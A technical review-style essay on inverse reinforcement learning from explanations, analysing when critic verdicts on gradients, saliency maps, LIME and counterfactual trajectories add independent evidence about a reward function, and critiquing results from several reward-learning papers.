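The claim about the program holds for the gradient of a state's reward but not for an explanation of why the system chose an action. Suppose a robot can reach a reward of 10 in three steps or a reward of 6 in one step. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the far reward is worth 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25 and the near one 6 × 0.5 = 3, so the robot chooses the near one. With γ = 0.9, the far reward is worth 7.29 and the near one 5.4, so it chooses the far one. "I went this way because the reward there was worth more" is true in both cases, although the robot made opposite choices under the same reward function.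 The choice also depends on the transitions. If the way to the far reward is blocked half the time, its value at γ = 0.9 falls to 3.65 and the robot chooses the near one again.

Suppose the robot goes for the near reward and the critic objects that it should have gone for the far one. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.5 will conclude that the far reward is worth more than 24, since 24 × 0.125 = 3. With a discount of 0.9, the far reward only has to be worth more than about 7.4. If the critic discounts future rewards less than the learner assumes, the learner will mistake this difference in discounting for a disagreement about the reward.

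This breaks conditional independence whenever the discount is uncertain and D contains information about it. Demonstrations by patient people make a high discount more probable, which in turn makes it more probable that the critic will favour the far reward, with the reward function unchanged throughout. The learner then has to keep a joint posterior:

$$P(R, \gamma \mid D, C) \propto P(C \mid R, \gamma)\,P(D \mid R, \gamma)\,P(R, \gamma)$$

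The recordings D and the verdicts C can be independent again given both R and γ. More generally, the learner can treat anything besides the reward that affects both D and C as another unknown. Each added unknown makes the posterior harder to compute and gives the learner another way to account for a verdict without changing its beliefs about the reward.

The 2024 restatement describes a wider framework in which the agent explains its behaviour and the critic judges both the behaviour and the explanation. The independence clause appears in the part about REVEALE, where the system still explains rewards. It does not apply to explanations of behaviour unless the transitions and discount are fixed and the critic knows them.

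### Explanations that depend on other states

LIME's explanation of the reward at a state depends on which neighbouring states it uses. Suppose a state has one feature x and the reward is r = x². At x = 1, the gradient is 2. A line through the rewards at x = 1 and x = 2 has slope 3, while a line through those at x = 0 and x = 1 has slope 1. Neighbours spread evenly on both sides of x = 1 would give a slope of 2.

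If the program takes the neighbours from the recordings, the explanation depends on D. Suppose the intended reward is x² and the critic, thinking of the gradient at x = 1, gives 2 as the correct score. If the recordings contain x = 1 and x = 2, the program computes a slope of 3 for x², so ILV's hard likelihood eliminates the intended reward even though the critic answered correctly. Another candidate, r = 2x, has slope 2 everywhere and remains.

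Fixing the neighbourhood in advance solves half of this problem. The explanation is then a function of the state, the reward and a known rule, and the learner can condition on the rule as it does on the question. But the critic must also have the same neighbourhood in mind, and most people who are asked "how much does speed matter here?" won't have decided how far "here" extends. Mahmud and colleagues also point out that an error in ranked feedback can spread to many states with LIME, because it uses many neighbouring states, whereas a gradient needs only one.

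### Features that come from the recordings

A feature attribution can depend on D through the features themselves, which are often standardised before training by subtracting each feature's average in the data and dividing by its standard deviation. The gradient with respect to a standardised feature is the original weight times that standard deviation. If the weight for dogs is −1 and dogs appear in half of the recorded states, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the explanation gives dogs a score of −0.5. If they appear in one state in a hundred, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the score is about −0.1. A critic who sees −0.1 may reject the explanation because dogs seem to matter too little, even though the reward function is exactly the intended one. In LavaLand, no training state contains lava, so the lava feature's standard deviation is zero. Its score would then be zero or undefined,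 and the critic could no longer detect a wrong lava weight from states without lava.

The problem is worse if a neural network learns the features from D. If pedestrians and dogs always appear together, the network doesn't need to represent them separately to fit D, and may learn one feature for the whole group. All four candidate weights in the worked example then give this feature a score of −1. The critic sees the same explanation for all four, so any given verdict is equally probable under each, and their posteriors stay at ¼. Neither a soft nor a hard likelihood can help, because the explanation no longer distinguishes pedestrians from dogs. The designer has to supply features that people recognise, or learn them from a wider set of data than the rankings.

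Some explanations depend on D by design, such as those that point to the training examples behind a reward.

### Critics who know the recordings

So far, D and C have been connected through the program, but they can also be connected through the critic. In a small project, the person who ranked the drives may well also judge the explanations. If that person tends not to notice dogs, the oversight affects both the rankings and the verdicts. Knowing the intended reward does not remove this connection, because D still contains information about what the critic overlooks.

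A critic who watched the drives without ranking them can cause the same problem. When shown a high score for the combination of pedestrian and dogs, this critic may remember that the car always stopped for such groups and approve the score. That approval only repeats what was in the recordings, which did not distinguish R₂ from R₃.

Wrongly assuming that two pieces of evidence are independent given the reward can make a learner overconfident. Suppose the prior odds between reward functions A and B are even, and the rankings and the critic's verdict each favour A by 4:1. If the two are independent given the reward, the odds multiply to 16:1 and A has a probability of 16/17, or 0.94. If the critic merely repeats what the rankings show, the verdict would have been the same whichever reward was intended. Its likelihood ratio given the rankings is then 1:1, so the odds stay at 4:1 and the probability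 of A is 0.80. A learner that stops asking questions at 0.9 would be right to stop in the first case, but if it wrongly assumed independence, it would also stop in the second, with a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

A critic that partly repeats the rankings adds some evidence, but less than an independent critic would. Suppose the rankings and the critic's independent judgment each favour the true reward 80 percent of the time, but the critic copies the rankings half the time. If the rankings favour A, the critic will too with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if A is the true reward, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if B is. The critic's verdict then supports A by 1.5:1, rather than the 4:1 it would provide if it were independent. The combined odds for A are 6:1, a probability of about 0.86.

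Double counting can also change which reward seems more probable. If another critic, who has never seen the recordings, favours B at 8:1, counting the repeated evidence once gives A-to-B odds of 4:8, so B leads with a probability of 0.67. Counting it twice gives 16:8, so A leads with the same probability. Without that critic's verdict, ten verdicts that all repeat the rankings would make the apparent odds for A about four million to one.

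Some critics adapt to what the learner seems to believe. Jeon and colleagues cite empirical studies in which people reward or punish a robot for doing better or worse than they expected. They model this with the Bradley-Terry formula, comparing the robot's trajectory with the one the person expected. With β = 1, someone who expected a trajectory worth 3 praises one worth 5 with 88 percent probability, and someone who expected 7 praises it with 12 percent probability. People base these expectations largely on what they have already seen the robot do. If critics of explanations behave similarly, one who has read several bad explanations may approve a mediocre one, and ILV will store it as an oracle explanation.

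A critic may also exaggerate on purpose. A critic who sees that the learner ignores dogs might give them a score of −0.8, while wanting −0.5, to make sure the correction has an effect. If the learner treats this as the exact explanation, the hard likelihood rules out the intended reward. In principle the learner can allow for both habits, because it has access to the explanations the critic has seen. Its likelihood would have to depend on the whole sequence of earlier questions and on how this critic reacts to them, not only on the distance between two explanations.

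### Harmless rewards with unfamiliar explanations

Even a perfectly independent critic can reject a reward function that would have led to good behaviour. Potential shaping changes the reward for many moves without changing the optimal policy, so two reward functions can lead to the same behaviour but have very different explanations.

Consider a robot in a corridor with squares A and B and a goal beyond B, where the episode ends. The discount is 0.9. The intended reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. A shaped version adds a potential of −2 at A, −1 at B and 0 at the goal. A third reward function is the intended one plus a small bonus of 0.2 for standing still at B:

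| Move | Intended reward | Shaped version | Bonus at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Stay at B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| B to goal | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the explanation is the relevant column, and the critic ranks explanations by Euclidean distance from the intended one. The shaped version is 1.70 away and the bonus version 0.2, so the critic prefers the bonus version. But a robot with the shaped reward goes to the goal, while a robot with the bonus can collect 0.2 at every step forever. The discounted total is 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, compared with 1 for reaching the goal, so the robot with the bonus stands next to the goal and never enters. The critic's ranking is correct by ILV's standard, but it eliminates the better candidate.

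If the intended reward is among the candidates, the learner can still find it through later questions. A learner that holds only a sample of reward functions may not have the intended one, and the shaped version may have been the best candidate in its sample.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, propose converting each reward function into a simpler equivalent before showing it to anyone. Their program searches over all shaped versions for the one with the lowest cost:

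$$r' = \arg\min_{\hat r \,\sim\, r} J(\hat r)$$

Here r̂ ∼ r means that r̂ and r differ only by potential shaping, and J measures how hard a reward function is to understand. One choice for J is the average size of the reward over all moves, which favours functions that are zero nearly everywhere. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth functions. On a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 1 in one corner, Jenner and Gleave added several kinds of shaping to the reward, including shaping from a random potential, and the program recovered something close to the original each time.

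The simplest equivalent reward does not always match how a person thinks of the task. In the corridor, minimising the average size of the rewards gives 0 for each move towards the goal, −0.09 for staying at A, −0.1 for staying at B and −0.19 for going back. The intended and shaped columns both convert to this list, so a critic can no longer favour one over the other. The bonus column converts to a different list. But someone who thinks of the task as earning a point at the end might not recognise it in a list of small penalties. Jenner and Gleave suggest using several cost functions and letting the user choose among the results.

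Results with learned rewards were weaker. On the grids, reward functions learned from comparisons still looked very noisy after conversion, and those learned from demonstrations were further off. In mountain car, a standard control task, the converted rewards were clearly simpler, but some noise remained. The program could remove all the shaping from the true mountain-car reward, so the remaining noise was probably real error in the learned reward. Conversion is therefore useful even when the result is noisy, because a critic who rejects a converted explanation is less likely to be objecting only to shaping.

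Some objections to shaping are valid. Jenner and Gleave note that shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so training on two reward functions with the same optimal policies may produce different policies. People's standards may also be shaped, since people often reward progress toward a goal as well as reaching it.

REVEALE's state-only rewards restrict shaping but usually do not eliminate it, as Skalse and colleagues show. A potential with the same value k everywhere adds (γ − 1)k to every reward, which subtracts 1 when k = 10 and γ = 0.9. A displayed reward of −0.1 would become −1.1, but the gradient would not change, so critics who judge only the gradient would give the same verdict on both. In a deterministic environment where rewards also depend on the action, every potential is possible again.

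Sensitivity to shaping is partly a strength. Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each can distinguish some pair of reward functions that the other cannot. They add that most common sources fail to distinguish similar sets of reward functions. Explanations are different enough to meet the condition because they can distinguish rewards that rankings of whole trajectories cannot, though some of the ambiguity they remove was harmless.

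### One likelihood for each kind of feedback

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, apply the same independence assumption to four kinds of feedback at once. Each kind has its own likelihood, and all four refer to a single reward function:

$$P(R \mid D_1, \dots, D_4) \propto P(R)\,\prod_{m=1}^{4} P(D_m \mid R)$$

The method models comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that an expert giving a demonstration is more likely to take an action the more discounted reward that action makes available. It treats a rating as a sign that the trajectory's total reward, plus some noise, falls between two cutpoints on a scale. The cutpoints can be unevenly spaced, since people may find it easier to move from a 3 to a 4 than from a 4 to a 5. For emergency stops, the modeled chance that the person steps in grows with the robot's accumulated mistakes, with older mistakes counting for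 less. A neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action, and training fits the network to all four kinds of feedback while staying close to the prior.

Earlier work often trained a separate reward function on each kind of feedback and combined them afterwards. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) defined six kinds of feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* and concluded that modelling them jointly can perform well but needs further exploration. Separately trained rewards may differ in scale and shaping, so their average may not be meaningful. On a grid with a cliff, averaging scored 55 and the joint posterior scored 100, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a nearly optimal one scores 100.

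Baur and colleagues reached 100, 100 and 95 on three grids with all four kinds of feedback, compared with 84, 95 and 78 for the best single kind on each. Part of the gain came from having more data. When they held the total amount of data fixed, the best single kind often beat the mixture on the grids. On a moon-landing simulation, demonstrations alone did better than all four kinds together, even when the total amount wasn't fixed.

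The joint posterior was robust to some kinds of bad feedback. Baur and colleagues corrupted one kind at a time while the learner still treated it as sound. Corrupting comparisons, ratings or stops left the score at 90 percent or more of its normal level on both the cliff grid and a grid with sparse rewards. Corrupting demonstrations reduced it to 38 and 50 percent, respectively.

These experiments don't test the independence assumption, because they satisfy it by construction. A program used the true reward to generate each comparison, rating, demonstration and stop separately. Even when Baur and colleagues corrupted all four kinds of feedback, the errors in one kind were independent of the errors in the others. A real person who overlooks dogs would overlook them in all four. The learner would then treat one oversight as four independent pieces of evidence, and no kind of feedback could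 correct the others. Baur and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may contain systematic biases and leave these to future work.

The four kinds of feedback don't include verdicts on explanations, but *MAVRL* accepts any feedback with a likelihood, so P(C|R) could be a fifth factor. Baur and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs no hand-set weights between the kinds. REVEALE's neural version does weight its verdicts, by λ, which is useful if the verdicts partly repeat the rankings. For the critic who copies half the time, raising the critic's 4:1 ratio to the power λ, with λ at about 0.3, gives the correct 1.5:1. Multiplying the likelihoods without weights is correct only if they already account for everything the different kinds of feedback share.

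### Conditions for leaving out the recordings

A learner can use P(C|R) in place of P(C|D,R), and can expect the verdicts to count only against rewards that would lead to worse behaviour, if:

1. The program computes each explanation from the state and the candidate reward. Anything else it uses, such as a discount, LIME's neighbours or the scale of the features, is fixed in advance, and the critic understands it the same way.
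2. The features keep apart the things that the critic cares about separately, even if those things always occur together in the recordings.
3. The learner stores every verdict with the state and the explanations that the critic saw, and its likelihood uses them.
4. The learner or chance picks the test states. If the critic picks them, the likelihood either includes that choice or takes the state as given and forgoes the extra information.
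5. The critic did not rank the recordings and has not seen them, or the learner allows for mistakes that the rankings and the verdicts have in common.
6. The critic compares each explanation with the intended reward, and not with earlier explanations or with what the learner seems to need to hear.
7. Rewards that differ only by harmless shaping have the same explanation, either because the explanation ignores the difference or because the program converts them to a common form first.

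## How much does each type of explanation reveal about the reward?

Even when all these conditions hold, a verdict can only distinguish between rewards that have different explanations. Mahmud and colleagues prove three results about how far verdicts on gradients and saliency maps can narrow down a linear reward, R(s) = w·φ(s). The proofs assume that the critic is infallible and shares the system's measure of similarity, and that the intended reward is also linear. LIME needs no separate proof because it matches the gradient in the linear case.

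### One exact gradient

The gradient of a linear reward is its list of weights, so a critic who gives the oracle explanation gives the intended weights, w\*. A candidate is ruled out unless its weights equal w\*. One explanation at one state is therefore enough to identify the weights, without using the ranked trajectories.

With cosine similarity, every positive multiple of w\* passes too. The remaining candidates form a half-line, which has no volume, so the ambiguity measured by volume is zero. The unknown scale doesn't affect the choice of policy, but it matters if the system later adds the learned reward to something with fixed units, such as the cost of fuel, because the scale then determines which of the two has more weight.

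The larger difficulty is that the critic has to state what the learner is meant to infer. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid world with lava in which the intended weights are −1 for distance to the goal, −8 for standing on lava, −2 for standing next to lava and −0.05 for each step. Most people could say that standing on lava is the worst of these, but few could say that it is 160 times as bad as a step. Anyone who could would not need inverse reinforcement learning, because they could specify the weights directly. In their workshop paper, Mahmud and colleagues call this kind of explanation the best case for REVEALE and say that it is often hard to obtain.

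### Random pairs of gradients

For rankings, suppose the critic prefers the gradient a of one reward to the gradient b of another. Under cosine similarity, the intended weights w must then point more nearly in the direction of a than of b:

$$\frac{w \cdot \hat a}{\lVert w \rVert} > \frac{w \cdot \hat b}{\lVert w \rVert} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w \cdot (\hat a - \hat b) > 0$$

The hats mean that a and b have been rescaled to length 1. The weights that satisfy the inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and the boundary divides the space of weights into two equal halves. To keep volumes finite, Mahmud and colleagues consider only weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. If each verdict removes half of whatever volume is left, k verdicts leave 1/2ᵏ of it. Setting that equal to 1 − x/100 gives the number of verdicts that removes x percent:

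$$k = \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{1 - x/100}\right)$$

For 90 percent, k is 3.3, so four pairs are enough. For 99 percent it is 6.6, so seven are enough.

Oddly, this formula doesn't include the number of features. Mahmud and colleagues take the halving step from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), which derived it for ranked trajectories. The first random ranking rules out half of all possible weights. Brown and colleagues assume that every wrong reward contradicts about the same number of possible rankings, so that the second ranking rules out half of the remainder, and so on. But a reward that is nearly right contradicts very few rankings, so they tend not to rule it out.

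Neither paper calculates how much this matters, but it can be worked out for two features. Suppose the weights are equally likely to point in any direction. A random boundary separates a candidate from the intended weights with probability θ/180, where θ is the angle between them in degrees. At 90 degrees, a candidate remains after four rankings with probability 1/16, as the formula predicts. At 18 degrees, the probability is 0.9⁴, or 0.66. Averaged over all angles, k rankings leave 1/(k + 1) of the volume, which is a fifth after four rankings and an eighth after seven. Removing 90 percent of the volume takes nine rankings, and removing 99 percent takes 99.

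The formula is more accurate when there are more features, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any given one. With ten features, four random rankings leave about 8 percent of the volume and seven leave about 1.7 percent, compared with 6.3 and 0.8 percent under the formula. So the estimate that four pairs rule out 90 percent of the volume is about right for a reward with many features, but badly wrong for a reward with two.

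All of this assumes the pairs are random. Mahmud and colleagues note that their proof requires the explanations to be random vectors, which may not hold in practice, and Brown and colleagues call random sampling infeasible. ILV instead compares the MAP reward with a draw from the current posterior, which can work better than a random pair. Once few candidates remain, a random boundary will usually miss them all, but the boundary between two surviving candidates passes through the middle of the survivors. In the two-feature case, if both explanations come from a uniform posterior over the surviving directions, four rankings leave about 10 percent of the directions on average and seven leave about 2 percent.

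Asking about more states does not help in the linear case, because ranking the same two candidates produces the same constraint at every state. To learn more, the system has to find new candidates to compare.

### What a small volume can still contain

Even after the rankings have removed 99.9 percent of the volume, a reward with ten features can remain quite uncertain. Directions in ten-dimensional space can vary in nine independent ways, so shrinking a narrow cone to 0.1 percent of its volume reduces its width only to 0.001^(1/9), or about 0.46, of what it was.

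The same point holds if the learner starts from every possible direction. The most compact region around the intended direction that contains 0.1 percent of them extends 35 degrees on every side. (These figures are not in the papers either; they assume that the weights fill a ball.) If the ten intended weights are equal in size, a candidate that gives zero weight to one feature is 18 degrees from the intended direction, and one that gives zero weight to three is 33 degrees away. A learner could therefore rule out 99.9 percent of all rewards and still keep one that gives zero weight to lava, dogs and water.

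Larian and colleagues also measure ambiguity by volume, and their experiments show that this measure can fail to correspond to behaviour. They compared four kinds of feedback from an infallible simulated teacher in a small grid world. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest volume, because each one implies that its path is at least as good as every alternative, while a comparison adds only one constraint. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the smallest volume, because they can rank any two trajectories, not just the best against the rest.

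Emergency stops ranked last on both measures. Yet in the lava world they led to better behaviour than comparisons when a program drew the queries at random. Two randomly chosen trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched lava, so most comparisons gave no information about the weight on lava, which was the largest. Most stops happened just before the robot entered lava, where that weight matters. When Larian and colleagues instead had a program choose environments and queries that covered as many constraints as possible, every kind of feedback brought the loss close to zero on layouts the learner had not seen.

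Rankings of gradients should suffer less from this problem than rankings of trajectories. In LavaLand, the recordings barely constrain the lava weight, so candidates drawn from the posterior will differ widely in it. A critic who ranks two of their gradients is largely ranking their lava weights. Larian and colleagues prove that trajectory feedback from one environment constrains the weights only in directions that correspond to differences between possible trajectories there. If another environment allows differences in new directions, some wrong reward will fit unlimited feedback from the first and fail in the second. Gradients don't have this limit, because two candidates can differ in any weight. This is a stronger argument for explanations than the halving formula, because it identifies information that more recordings from the same environment cannot provide.

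### Explanations without signs

The third result is that saliency maps leave the signs of the weights undetermined, because they show only the weights' sizes. If the critic supplies the correct map, every candidate whose weights have the right sizes is consistent with it, whatever their signs. Each non-zero weight can be positive or negative, so with d features up to 2ᵈ candidates remain, which is 32 for five features and 1,024 for ten.

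These 2ᵈ separate points have zero total volume, so measuring ambiguity by volume would treat a correct saliency map as having removed all of it, just like a correct gradient. Mahmud and colleagues instead count the candidates here, which shows the difference between the saliency map and the gradient. The two measures they allow can therefore disagree about whether a learner has finished.

The ranked trajectories eliminate some of the sign patterns. Suppose the intended weights for failing to stop are −0.75 for a pedestrian and −0.25 for a dog, and the two always appear together in the recordings. Making the pedestrian weight positive would give the recorded scene a positive total, so driving on would rank above stopping, which contradicts the rankings. But with weights of −0.75 and +0.25, the total is −0.5, so stopping still ranks first. This candidate also has a perfect saliency map, yet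 it rewards the car for hitting a dog when no pedestrian is present.

We can also compare the two kinds of explanation using Skalse and colleagues' notion of indistinguishable rewards. If exact gradients can't distinguish two rewards, exact saliency maps at the same states can't either, because rewards with the same gradient always have the same saliency map. This holds for neural networks as well as for linear rewards.

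### Five small test worlds

Mahmud and colleagues tested all three kinds of explanation in five simulated domains. WaterWorld, DogWalk and LavaLand have linear rewards. The other two have non-linear rewards, which the learner represents with a four-layer neural network:

- In AVNav, a route-planning problem, the system has to choose roads that are safe and comfortable. Each state is a stretch of road, with features such as potholes, average speed, accident history and the quality of the mobile network. In the recordings, roads with good reception also tend to have bad accident records.
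- In CoinRush, the system collects coins and avoids enemies. Coins and enemies have fixed colours in the recordings and can have other colours in the test.

The training trajectories came from deliberately imperfect solutions to a set of training problems. The test problems had different starting states and different locations for the dangerous regions. Mahmud and colleagues averaged their results over 60 runs, each with a fresh dataset. They compared REVEALE with the two methods it builds on, neither of which uses explanations. The comparison was with B-REX, the random walk over weights, for linear rewards and with T-REX for neural networks.

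They first varied the number of trajectories from 2 to 2,048 and measured how often the baselines ranked pairs of test trajectories correctly. Accuracy stopped rising at 128 trajectories for B-REX and at 1,024 for T-REX. Every method ranked its own training data almost perfectly, so the remaining errors came from situations the data did not cover. They then fixed the number of trajectories at those levels and varied the number of ranked explanations from 2 to 512. Accuracy peaked at 64 explanations for linear rewards and 256 for neural networks.

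Sixty-four rankings is far more than the four or seven pairs in the theorem. If every ranking halved the volume, 64 would leave about one part in 18 billion billion, and accuracy should have stopped improving long before then. Accuracy doesn't directly measure volume, and an imprecise random walk could also slow the learner down. Still, we would expect this gap if most rankings remove much less than half of the remaining volume.

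The average rewards in the test problems were as follows, with ranked explanations in the three middle columns:

| Domain | Baseline | Gradient | Saliency map | LIME | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −5.07 | −3.58 |
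| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 | 29.34 |

The last column gives the score of a policy computed from the true reward. In the three linear domains, ranked gradients match that score almost exactly. In AVNav, they close about two thirds of the gap between the baseline's score and that of the true-reward policy, and the worst case improves from −24.0 to −4.7. Exact oracle gradients do only somewhat better there, at −4.08. The proof that one gradient is enough does not cover neural networks, whose gradients vary from state to state.

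Mahmud and colleagues also measured how often the learned policies avoided hazards. With ranked gradients or LIME, the system avoided water and lava in its test runs and ran into people or dogs in only about 11 percent of cases. The baseline failed in all three linear domains. In new states, the baselines often rated good states too low or bad ones too high, while REVEALE's ratings were closer to proportional.

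### A correct map and a worse driver

In DogWalk, the system that learned from saliency maps scored −15.6, far below the −4.19 of the baseline without explanations. Its worst case was −23.0, compared with −6.8 for the baseline. Oracle saliency maps gave the same average as ranked ones, so better saliency feedback would not have helped.

Mahmud and colleagues explain that the maps identified dogs as important but not whether that importance was good or bad. They add that the baseline also has trouble with signs, so the missing sign alone doesn't explain why the saliency maps did so much worse. A likely reason is that the maps fix the size of the dog weight. Suppose DogWalk's separate features for a person, a dog and the combination of the two each have an intended weight of −1. A candidate reward function with weights of −1, +1 and −1 has the same saliency map and gives the recorded scene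 a total of −1, so it still ranks stopping above driving on. A baseline learner that is unsure about dogs can settle on a small weight, and its car will sometimes fail to stop for one. If a learner has the right size but the wrong sign, its optimised policy will steer towards dogs whenever it can.

LavaLand shows a milder version of this. Saliency maps raised the average from −7.72 to −5.50, still well below −2.50. In the workshop version of the experiment, the average was also −5.50, the worst case was −8.5 and the true reward scored −2.50. The average is exactly halfway between the worst case and the true reward's score, as it would be if the learner guessed the sign of the lava weight and was right half the time. But the conference paper gives −5.5 as both the average and the worst case, which guessing would not produce.

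Not knowing the sign is less of a problem when the learner has to work out which feature matters. Saliency maps did as well as gradients in WaterWorld, where the choice is between water and grid squares. They did almost as well as gradients in AVNav, although Mahmud and colleagues list it among the domains where signs are ambiguous. Good reception and bad accident records tend to go together in AVNav, but not always, so the ranked trajectories may have supplied some of the signs.

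Mahmud and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "REVEALE with any explanation improves the performance of traditional IRL methods". They base this on how accurately the system ranks test trajectories, and it may be true of that measure, but it is false of average reward in DogWalk. Accuracy and average reward can diverge because accuracy is averaged over many pairs of trajectories, most of which may not depend on the dog weight, while a policy optimized for the learned reward tends to reach whatever states that reward overrates.

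The DogWalk result is unlikely to be an accident of one set of runs, because saliency maps also scored below the baseline in the workshop version (−13.50 against −6.10), which used somewhat different settings. The workshop version also makes the general claim and contains a second possible exception. Ranked LIME explanations scored 32.0 in CoinRush against 33.3 for the baseline, though that difference is small compared with the variation between runs. The CoinRush baselines are hard to compare across versions, because the baseline reached 95 percent of the best possible score in the workshop paper and zero in the conference paper.

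Signed explanations improved average reward in nearly every test, and improved it greatly when the recordings left out something dangerous. Unsigned explanations helped when the system already had information about the direction of an effect from another source, but could do serious harm when it did not.

### Who the critic was

Neither version reports any human participants, and the number of verdicts makes it very unlikely that people gave them. For one kind of explanation in one domain, 60 runs require 3,840 rankings if the domain is linear (64 per run) and 15,360 if it is neural (256 per run). Three kinds of explanation in five domains require about 127,000 rankings for the ranked results alone. A program with access to the true reward could produce these in minutes by checking which explanation was closer to the right one.

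The workshop paper compares the accuracy of ranked gradients with that of "human-generated explanations". The later conference paper uses "Oracle-generated" in the same sentence, which better fits the definition of an oracle explanation.

A critic of this kind satisfies the assumptions behind the three proofs. It never errs or tires, and it measures similarity exactly as the learner does. The experiments show that ILV can turn correct verdicts into better rewards, including in situations missing from the recordings, and this was not obvious in advance for neural networks. They provide no evidence on whether a person could pick the better of two lists of scores for a stretch of road, either once or 256 times.

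### Pairs of trajectories as explanations

A critic can only judge an explanation they understand, and feature scores are only one way to explain a reward. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert) explains a reward by showing what it would have been if the system had acted differently. Each explanation gives two short stretches of behaviour that begin in the same state, and the average reward for each. If a car gets +4 for driving straight and +2 for swerving towards the next lane, a reader may guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

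Many alternatives are usually possible, so Wehner and colleagues score them on six criteria. A good alternative has a very different reward from the original but is otherwise similar to it. It differs from earlier explanations and begins at a moment when the choice of action matters. It is also short, and is something the system might plausibly do. One program searches for the alternative with the best weighted score by trying many continuations, which takes about 15 seconds per explanation. A simpler program deviates from the original for three steps and then follows the system's own policy, and a third chooses actions at random.

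Wehner and colleagues measured how much these explanations reveal by testing whether a reader could use them to predict rewards for new behaviour. They used a simulated burning building, a six-by-six grid with seven people to rescue and a fire extinguisher. *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023), the thesis behind the study, gives the true reward as 10 for each rescue and 1 for each step spent using the extinguisher. An algorithm learned a neural reward function from 1,000 expert trajectories, and the explanations described this learned reward.

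The reader was another neural network. It received 46 hand-made features of each stretch of behaviour, such as the distance to the nearest person, and was trained on 800 explanations to predict the reward of each stretch and the difference between the two rewards. Wehner and colleagues then compared its predictions with the learned reward on new examples, using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. The correlation stays the same if a constant is added to the rewards or if they are multiplied by a positive number, which is appropriate here because every episode lasts 75 steps.

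When the new examples came from the same program as the training examples, the correlation was at least 0.95. On a test set that mixed examples from all three programs, it was much lower:

| Source of the explanations | Predicting each reward | Predicting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Deviate, then follow the policy | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Random | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Carefully chosen explanations were clearly more informative than random ones. But even after 800 explanations, the correlation was 0.60, which accounts for only 36 percent of the variation in rewards. The drop from 0.95 suggests that the reader mostly learned how rewards vary among examples of a familiar kind. Wehner and colleagues suggest several reasons, including too few examples, information lost in the 46 features, and a learned reward that often gave different values to situations that looked alike.

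A pair of trajectories reveals much less than a gradient. For a linear reward with ten features, one gradient contains all ten weights, while a pair of trajectories provides two totals, so a reader would need at least five pairs to work out the weights. Trajectories also have to be possible in the environment. If the building has no lava, no route through it will reveal the reward for lava. However, trajectories work for any reward function and show the effect of a whole plan. A critic who can't interpret a list of derivatives may still easily see that the system ranks the wrong route higher.

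A critic also has to interpret an explanation before judging it, and ILV's likelihood leaves out that first step. It treats a rejection as evidence about the reward that the system explained. If the critic's impression of that reward only loosely matches it, the critic may reject the reward for a fault it doesn't have or approve it because they have misunderstood it. The probability of a verdict would then have to depend on how well the critic reads that type of explanation, which the study measured only for a neural network.

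The kinds of explanation would probably rank differently for people. Of the six criteria, a large difference in reward was most closely associated with how much the network learned, while keeping the explanation short made little difference. Wehner and colleagues warn against applying this to people, who can draw conclusions about only a few features at once. They tested one learned reward in one environment and name a study with human users as the next step.

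## What do people's own reasons add as evidence?

Someone who ranks one drive above another can usually say why. REVEALE does not ask for these reasons. Its critic judges explanations the system has computed, so the feedback is limited to the candidates the system presents. A passenger who says that dogs matter as much as people settles the case of the lone dog without reading any feature scores. But to learn from such a remark, the system has to interpret ordinary language and estimate what people would say if they wanted a given thing.

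### From words to weights

In an early attempt, *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) treated this as a regression problem. They recruited 208 people online to play a game in pairs. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see the values, and afterwards the teacher sent the learner a chat message.

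From these conversations the researchers built programs that could take the learner's place. The simplest one reduces a message to a number ζ for how positive or negative it is, and a list f of the features it is about. It assumes that ζ equals the weight of those features plus some random noise:

$$\zeta = f \cdot w + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The contents of f depend on the kind of message:

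| Kind of message | Example | Features in f |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | those of the objects the learner collected |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | those of the objects in that corner |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | those the teacher named |

The program scales f so that its entries sum to one, which makes f·w an average weight. Its belief about w is a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties are related. Each message changes the belief by a standard formula:

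$$\mu' = \mu + k\,(\zeta - f\cdot\mu), \qquad \Sigma' = \Sigma - k f^{\top}\Sigma, \qquad k = \frac{\Sigma f}{f^{\top}\Sigma f + \sigma^2}$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the message's tone and the tone the program predicted. The vector k distributes that difference over the weights. Among the weights the message concerns, the most uncertain ones change the most.

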